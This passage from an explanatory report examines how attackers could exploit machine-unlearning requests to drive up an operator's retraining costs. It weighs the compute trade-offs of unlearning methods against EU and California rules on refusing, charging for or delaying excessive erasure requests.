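### A fixed number of steps

Algorithms that run a preset number of steps for every deletion also limit the computation a poisoned record can cause. If some of the record's influence remains after the last step, a certified method masks it with noise, which lowers accuracy. Other methods may leave that influence in the model.

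*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* measured this trade-off on handwritten digits. Each of 100 requests deleted all the images from one writer.

| Steps per request | Share of full retraining | Average accuracy | Accuracy after the worst request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 81.0% | 77.4% |
| 15 | 7.5% | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| 31 | 15.5% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
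| 51 | 25.5% | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| 200 (full retraining) | 100% | 88.3% | – |

With five steps, an operator saves 97.5% of the computation, but the model makes about 60% more mistakes than a fully retrained one. With 51 steps, its accuracy is less than one percentage point lower.

When each request deletes one record, five steps are enough to keep accuracy at about 88.5%. At the same accuracy and privacy level, Neel and colleagues' method, Descent-to-Delete, needed about 340 steps per request. The number of steps needed by another method, Langevin Unlearning, grew by 474 with each request and exceeded that of full retraining after the third. An attacker could slow down Langevin Unlearning just by sending many requests.

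A fixed number of steps limits the computation for one request, but the total still grows with the number of requests. At 2.5% of a retraining each, 10,000 requests take as much computation as 250 retrainings. Batching requests helps less here than with full retraining, because the noise grows in proportion to the number of records in the batch. In this test, each extra step reduces the noise by about 2%, so a batch of ten single-record requests would need about 116 extra steps to keep the noise at its level for one record. Handling the ten requests separately takes only 50 steps in total.

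Setting the noise separately for each record can reduce the amount added for ordinary records. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) does this while keeping the number of updates fixed. Each request takes between half a pass and four passes over the data, depending on how many examples each update uses. A poisoned record with an unusually large influence would need more noise, so the attacker would damage the model's accuracy instead of adding computation.

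*Online Learning and Unlearning* (2025) describes a "passive" method for models that keep learning from new data, which adds no computation when a user asks for deletion. Here too, saving computation reduces accuracy. The paper's upper limit on the model's extra errors includes a term that grows with the square of the number of deletions, so ten times as many deletions make that term 100 times as large.

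### Hiding which deletions are costly

An operator can also make compute-heavy deletions rare and hard to predict. *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) limits the probability that a deletion forces the server to rerun part of the training. If that limit is 1%, 1,000 requests cause at most ten reruns on average. The guarantee assumes that nobody chooses deletions in response to earlier results. An attacker who can tell which requests caused a rerun, for example from how long they took, may be able to break that assumption.

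Lu and colleagues reduce the number of deletions that need heavy computation by training a linear classifier on only a selection of the records. Deleting a record that was not used in training requires no change to the classifier. Such selection usually favours records that the classifier labels with low confidence, so an attacker could try to craft records that would be selected.

Spare copies of a model can keep a service running during a rebuild. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) describes a system in which several instances of the model answer queries, and each deletion has a small chance ρ of making any one of them unusable. The operator rebuilds that instance immediately while the others keep answering queries. The operator also keeps secret which records matter to which instance, so an attacker can choose only how fast to send requests.

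With three instances and ρ = 0.5%, the operator must rebuild an instance about once every 67 deletions. This schedule needs at most 5.5 times as many rebuilds as the best possible schedule, which would require knowing all future requests in advance.

An outage occurs if the other instances also fail during a rebuild. With p instances and an average of m deletions during a rebuild, the probability is about

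(1 − e^(−ρm))^(p − 1)

| Deletions during one rebuild | Chance of an outage, 3 instances | Chance of an outage, 5 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.0006% |
| 100 | 15% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 84% | 71% |

Two extra instances make outages very unlikely at ordinary rates of deletion requests but do little to prevent them when the rate is very high. To keep the risk of an outage below 1% with three instances, the operator would have to process no more than about 21 deletions during each rebuild and queue the rest.

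## When the law lets an operator refuse, charge for or delay a request

Batching and quotas work only if the law lets an operator delay or refuse requests. In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", but only on certain grounds, such as when the operator no longer needs the data or the person has withdrawn the consent that made its use lawful.

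The right has exceptions too, including one for data needed in legal claims. An operator that suspects an attack could probably keep copies of the poisoned records as evidence, but the exception wouldn't clearly allow it to leave their influence in the model.

### How long the operator can take

Under Article 12(3), the operator has one month to tell the requester what it has done. It can take two more months if the complexity and number of the requests make this necessary, but it must tell the requester about the delay and the reasons for it within the first month. These deadlines apply to the reply, while the erasure itself must still happen without undue delay, so an operator that could easily delete a record this week shouldn't wait three months.

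In the text, "number" could mean the requests from one person or all the requests the operator receives. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepts that a temporary surge in access requests may justify extra time.

The deadline affects how often an operator has to retrain. In the earlier example of a company whose model takes 1,000 minutes to retrain, a monthly schedule would make users wait up to a month and 17 hours, slightly too long without an extension. Retraining every three weeks would meet the deadline and take about 17,400 minutes a year, still less than the 20,000 that unlearning takes when nobody attacks. Retraining a model like GPT-4 would take about 90 days, so even with the full extension, the operator would have to start almost as soon as a request arrived.

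### When a request is "excessive"

Requests are normally free. Under Article 12(5), the operator may charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act if a person's requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because they are repetitive. The operator has to prove that they are.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted "excessive" on 9 January 2025 in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R*, case C-416/23. A man had sent the Austrian data protection authority 77 similar complaints about different organisations in roughly 20 months, and the authority refused to act on one of them. The Court held that requests can't be excessive because of their number alone, and that the authority must also show that the person had an abusive intention.

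The judgment gives an example that resembles a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a huge number of complaints about organisations with which they have no connection. If their content and other circumstances show that the sender aims to paralyse the authority by flooding it, the authority may treat the complaints as excessive.

This case was about complaints to public authorities under Article 57(4), which uses almost the same words as Article 12(5). The CJEU held that an authority can't refuse a complaint because one person takes up far more of its resources than others do, since governments have to give authorities enough resources. The main difference is that nobody has to fund a company's unlearning, so a company has slightly more room to argue that it is overloaded. Overload still wouldn't prove that the requester intended it.

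The Court applied Article 12(5) directly in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), case C-526/24. According to the press release *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered abusive* (2026), a man subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked for access to his data 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he had done the same to many companies and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 in compensation.

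On 19 March 2026, the CJEU held that even a first access request can be excessive. The company must prove that the person made the request with abusive intent, rather than to learn how the company uses their data and check that this use is lawful. Public reports of similar behaviour can count as evidence but aren't enough on their own. The court also listed circumstances to consider, including whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon the request followed, and how they behaved.

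The law firm A&O Shearman divides this test into an objective element, that the request doesn't serve the purpose of the right, and a subjective element, that the requester has an abusive intention. The objective element is harder to apply to erasure requests than to access requests. Someone who requests access only to claim compensation may have no interest in the answer, but a slow-down attacker does want the operator to carry out the deletion.

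Even so, the reasoning probably covers erasure. Article 12(5) applies to both rights, and the Court described creating artificial conditions to gain an advantage as only one example of an abusive intention. A person who uploads a record solely to have it deleted artificially creates the need for erasure. The *F R* judgment also allows a finding of abuse when a complaint wasn't objectively necessary to protect the person's rights. But neither judgment decided an erasure case, so an operator that refuses on this basis is taking a legal risk.

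### The proposed change to the rule

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 12(5) as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. The amendment would let an operator refuse a request when the person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", as quoted in a commentary on Mondaq, a site for legal articles. The operator would only have to establish the abuse to a "reasonable level".

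The proposed ground covers abuse of the right of access, so it would not give an operator any new power to refuse an erasure request, although courts might still use it as guidance.

The law firm Freshfields reports that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to this wording. They wanted the test to be whether the person making the request has an abusive intention. The objection seems sensible, because people often use their data rights for other legitimate purposes, such as gathering evidence against an employer.

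The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its own position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council's text does refer to an abusive intention, such as when a person sends many identical or very similar requests solely to harm the operator.

That example fits a slow-down attack well, but "sole intent" would be hard to prove. Lewis Silkin says the change applies to requests under people's data rights but illustrates it with access requests, so its effect on erasure requests is uncertain. The change isn't law yet. The European Parliament has to agree its position before negotiations can begin, and EU leaders aim to finish by the end of 2027.

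### Whether erasure has to reach a trained model

If the operator only has to delete the record from its database, a slow-down attack fails because the deletion never triggers retraining. Whether deleting the record from the database is enough depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining someone's data from it, either by direct extraction or through queries. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Board's warning that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if its designers didn't intend this.

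Under this test, the answer can differ between models. A nearest-neighbour model contains its training records because it stores them, but a small linear classifier trained on thousands of images may reveal almost nothing about most of them. A poisoned record is more likely to leave a detectable trace because the attacker designs it to have an unusually large influence on the weights.

Suppose the model does contain the requester's data. Grasshoff and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether the operator has to retrain it.

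Juliussen and colleagues argue that Article 17 gives people a legal basis for demanding full retraining, because no other unlearning method has a proven guarantee. But certified removal and exact unlearning methods for random forests both come with proofs. A court could accept that the right to erasure covers the trained model and still allow the operator to use one of these methods instead of full retraining.

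The French data protection authority, CNIL, takes the other view. It says an operator may "in principle" reject an erasure request because retraining is very expensive. This argument is persuasive for a model like GPT-4, but much weaker for the company in the example, which can retrain for $25.

If the law lets people demand full retraining, an attacker doesn't need to craft a poisoned record, because any valid request forces the operator to retrain. If operators can refuse when retraining is too expensive, the law itself limits the damage, and the operators still exposed are those that can afford to retrain occasionally but not constantly.

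CNIL also suggests that operators generally can't identify a particular person within a model. Article 12(2) lets an operator refuse a request if it demonstrates that it can't identify the requester. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that this could become a "dangerous loophole". An operator using certified removal would have trouble arguing that it can't identify the requester, because the method's fast update calculates how much each deleted record changed the weights.

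It is also unclear whether an operator may refuse because unlearning would badly damage its model. Grasshoff and colleagues note that the GDPR must respect the freedom to run a business, and that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate. Filters that block certain answers leave the data in the model, so they may be acceptable only as an emergency measure when every other option is disproportionate.

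*Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026), a US law review article, raises a problem for both views. It argues that even a model that behaves exactly as if it had never seen a record may keep patterns that affect the person, so unlearning may not fully serve the aims of privacy law. It recommends exact or certified methods for legally significant requests and lighter filters for everyday safety, and says regulators should match the remedy to the seriousness of the harm. Under that approach, a regulator would have little reason to order expensive retraining over a record that somebody uploaded only so they could request its deletion.

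### California's deadlines and bulk deletion

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business has 45 days to respond to a resident's request to delete information it collected from them, and can extend this to 90 days if necessary. The Act's rule on excessive requests closely follows the GDPR's: the business may charge a fee, and it must prove that the request is excessive. The CJEU's rulings don't bind California courts, so "excessive" may have a different meaning there.

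California has gone further than the EU in writing AI into its definition of personal information. A 2024 amendment, Assembly Bill 1008, says that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". That wording seems aimed at chatbots that can repeat someone's address. A classifier that only labels an image as a 3 or an 8 seems to fall outside it, though other parts of the definition might still cover such a classifier.

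California's Delete Act sets separate rules for data brokers, which sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. A resident makes one free deletion request on a state platform, and it goes to every registered broker. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and process them within another 45 days.

| Rule | Time to act | Possible extension |
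|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 1 month | 2 months |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | 45 days | 45 days |
| Delete Act | 45 days after collecting requests, which brokers must do at least every 45 days | – |

The platform is designed for bulk deletion. Brokers receive requests in lists, so a large number arriving together is normal and isn't evidence of anyone's motives. The schedule also suits batching. A broker that collected requests every 45 days and retrained a model once per list would retrain about eight times a year, however many people signed up.

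The fine for ignoring a list is $200 per request for each day of delay, so leaving 500 requests for 30 days could cost $3 million. But the platform would be a poor tool for a slow-down attack, because an attacker who uploads records directly to an operator isn't dealing with a data broker, and the state checks that people using the platform live in California.

### Five hundred requests for poisoned records

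Suppose 500 accounts each contribute one poisoned record to the company in the earlier example, then send one valid deletion request each. If every request forces a separate retraining, the company needs 500,000 minutes of machine time, or almost a year on one machine, which costs $12,500. If it handles all the requests in one retraining, it needs 1,000 minutes, which costs $25.

Under the GDPR, the company has several possible responses.

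| Response | What the company has to show | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse because Article 17 doesn't apply | The record isn't the requester's personal data, or no ground for erasure exists | Possible for some records, but withdrawn consent is usually a ground |
| Ask for proof of identity | Reasonable doubt about who is asking | Good against fake accounts, weak against real people |
| Refuse or charge because the request is excessive | An abusive intention | Possible with good evidence |
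| Refuse to retrain because of cost | Retraining is disproportionately expensive | Weak at $25 |
| Take up to two more months | The complexity and number of requests make this necessary | Good for separate retrainings, weak if one retraining covers them all |

The company can't easily argue that the requests are repetitive, because each account was used for only one. If one person controls all 500 accounts, the company can treat the requests as that person's, but their number alone isn't enough to justify refusing or charging for them. The company would also need evidence of the person's purpose, such as accounts opened in the same hour, uploads altered in the same way, or a message threatening to run up its computing bill.

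The company can use the circumstances listed in the *Brillen Rottler* case as a checklist. The account holders uploaded their records voluntarily, and they may have asked for deletion soon after the company trained on them. But an attacker can wait a year before asking, and honest users also upload photos voluntarily and change their minds.

A record's unusually large influence on the model is weak evidence of intent, and its strength depends on when the requests arrive. If all 500 hostile requests arrive in one month, alongside about 833 honest ones, the earlier filter (which catches 90% of hostile requests and 5% of honest ones) flags 450 hostile and 42 honest requests. If the hostile requests are spread over the year, it flags 450 hostile and 500 honest requests, so refusing every flagged request would turn away more honest requests than hostile ones.

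A wrongful refusal can itself make an operator liable for damages, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Refusing 450 hostile requests saves the company at most $11,250, so a dozen awards of €1,000 would exceed that saving. Claimants must prove actual damage, and the CJEU ruled out compensation for people whose own conduct was the determining cause of it. These limits would make it hard for an attacker to win a claim, but they might not stop an honest user from winning one.

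The case is harder if the attacker has recruited 500 real people. The company would have to show that each requester had an abusive intention, and proof about the organiser might not be enough. The group could look much like the writers' guild withdrawing its novels.

Charging a fee requires the same proof as refusing, so the company can't use fees as a routine deterrent. In the *F R* case, the CJEU said that an authority may prefer a fee because it discourages abuse and interferes less with people's rights, but doesn't have to try one before refusing. The fee has to reflect the administrative costs of the request. Even if these include computing costs, which is unclear under the GDPR, each user's share of one retraining would be five cents.

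The company has little time to gather its evidence, because Article 12(4) requires it to explain a refusal within one month of receiving the request and tell the person that they can complain to an authority or go to court. The two-month extension gives it longer to carry out a deletion, but doesn't clearly give it longer to decide whether to refuse. Deleting all 500 records in one retraining would cost $25, which is less than an hour of a lawyer's time.
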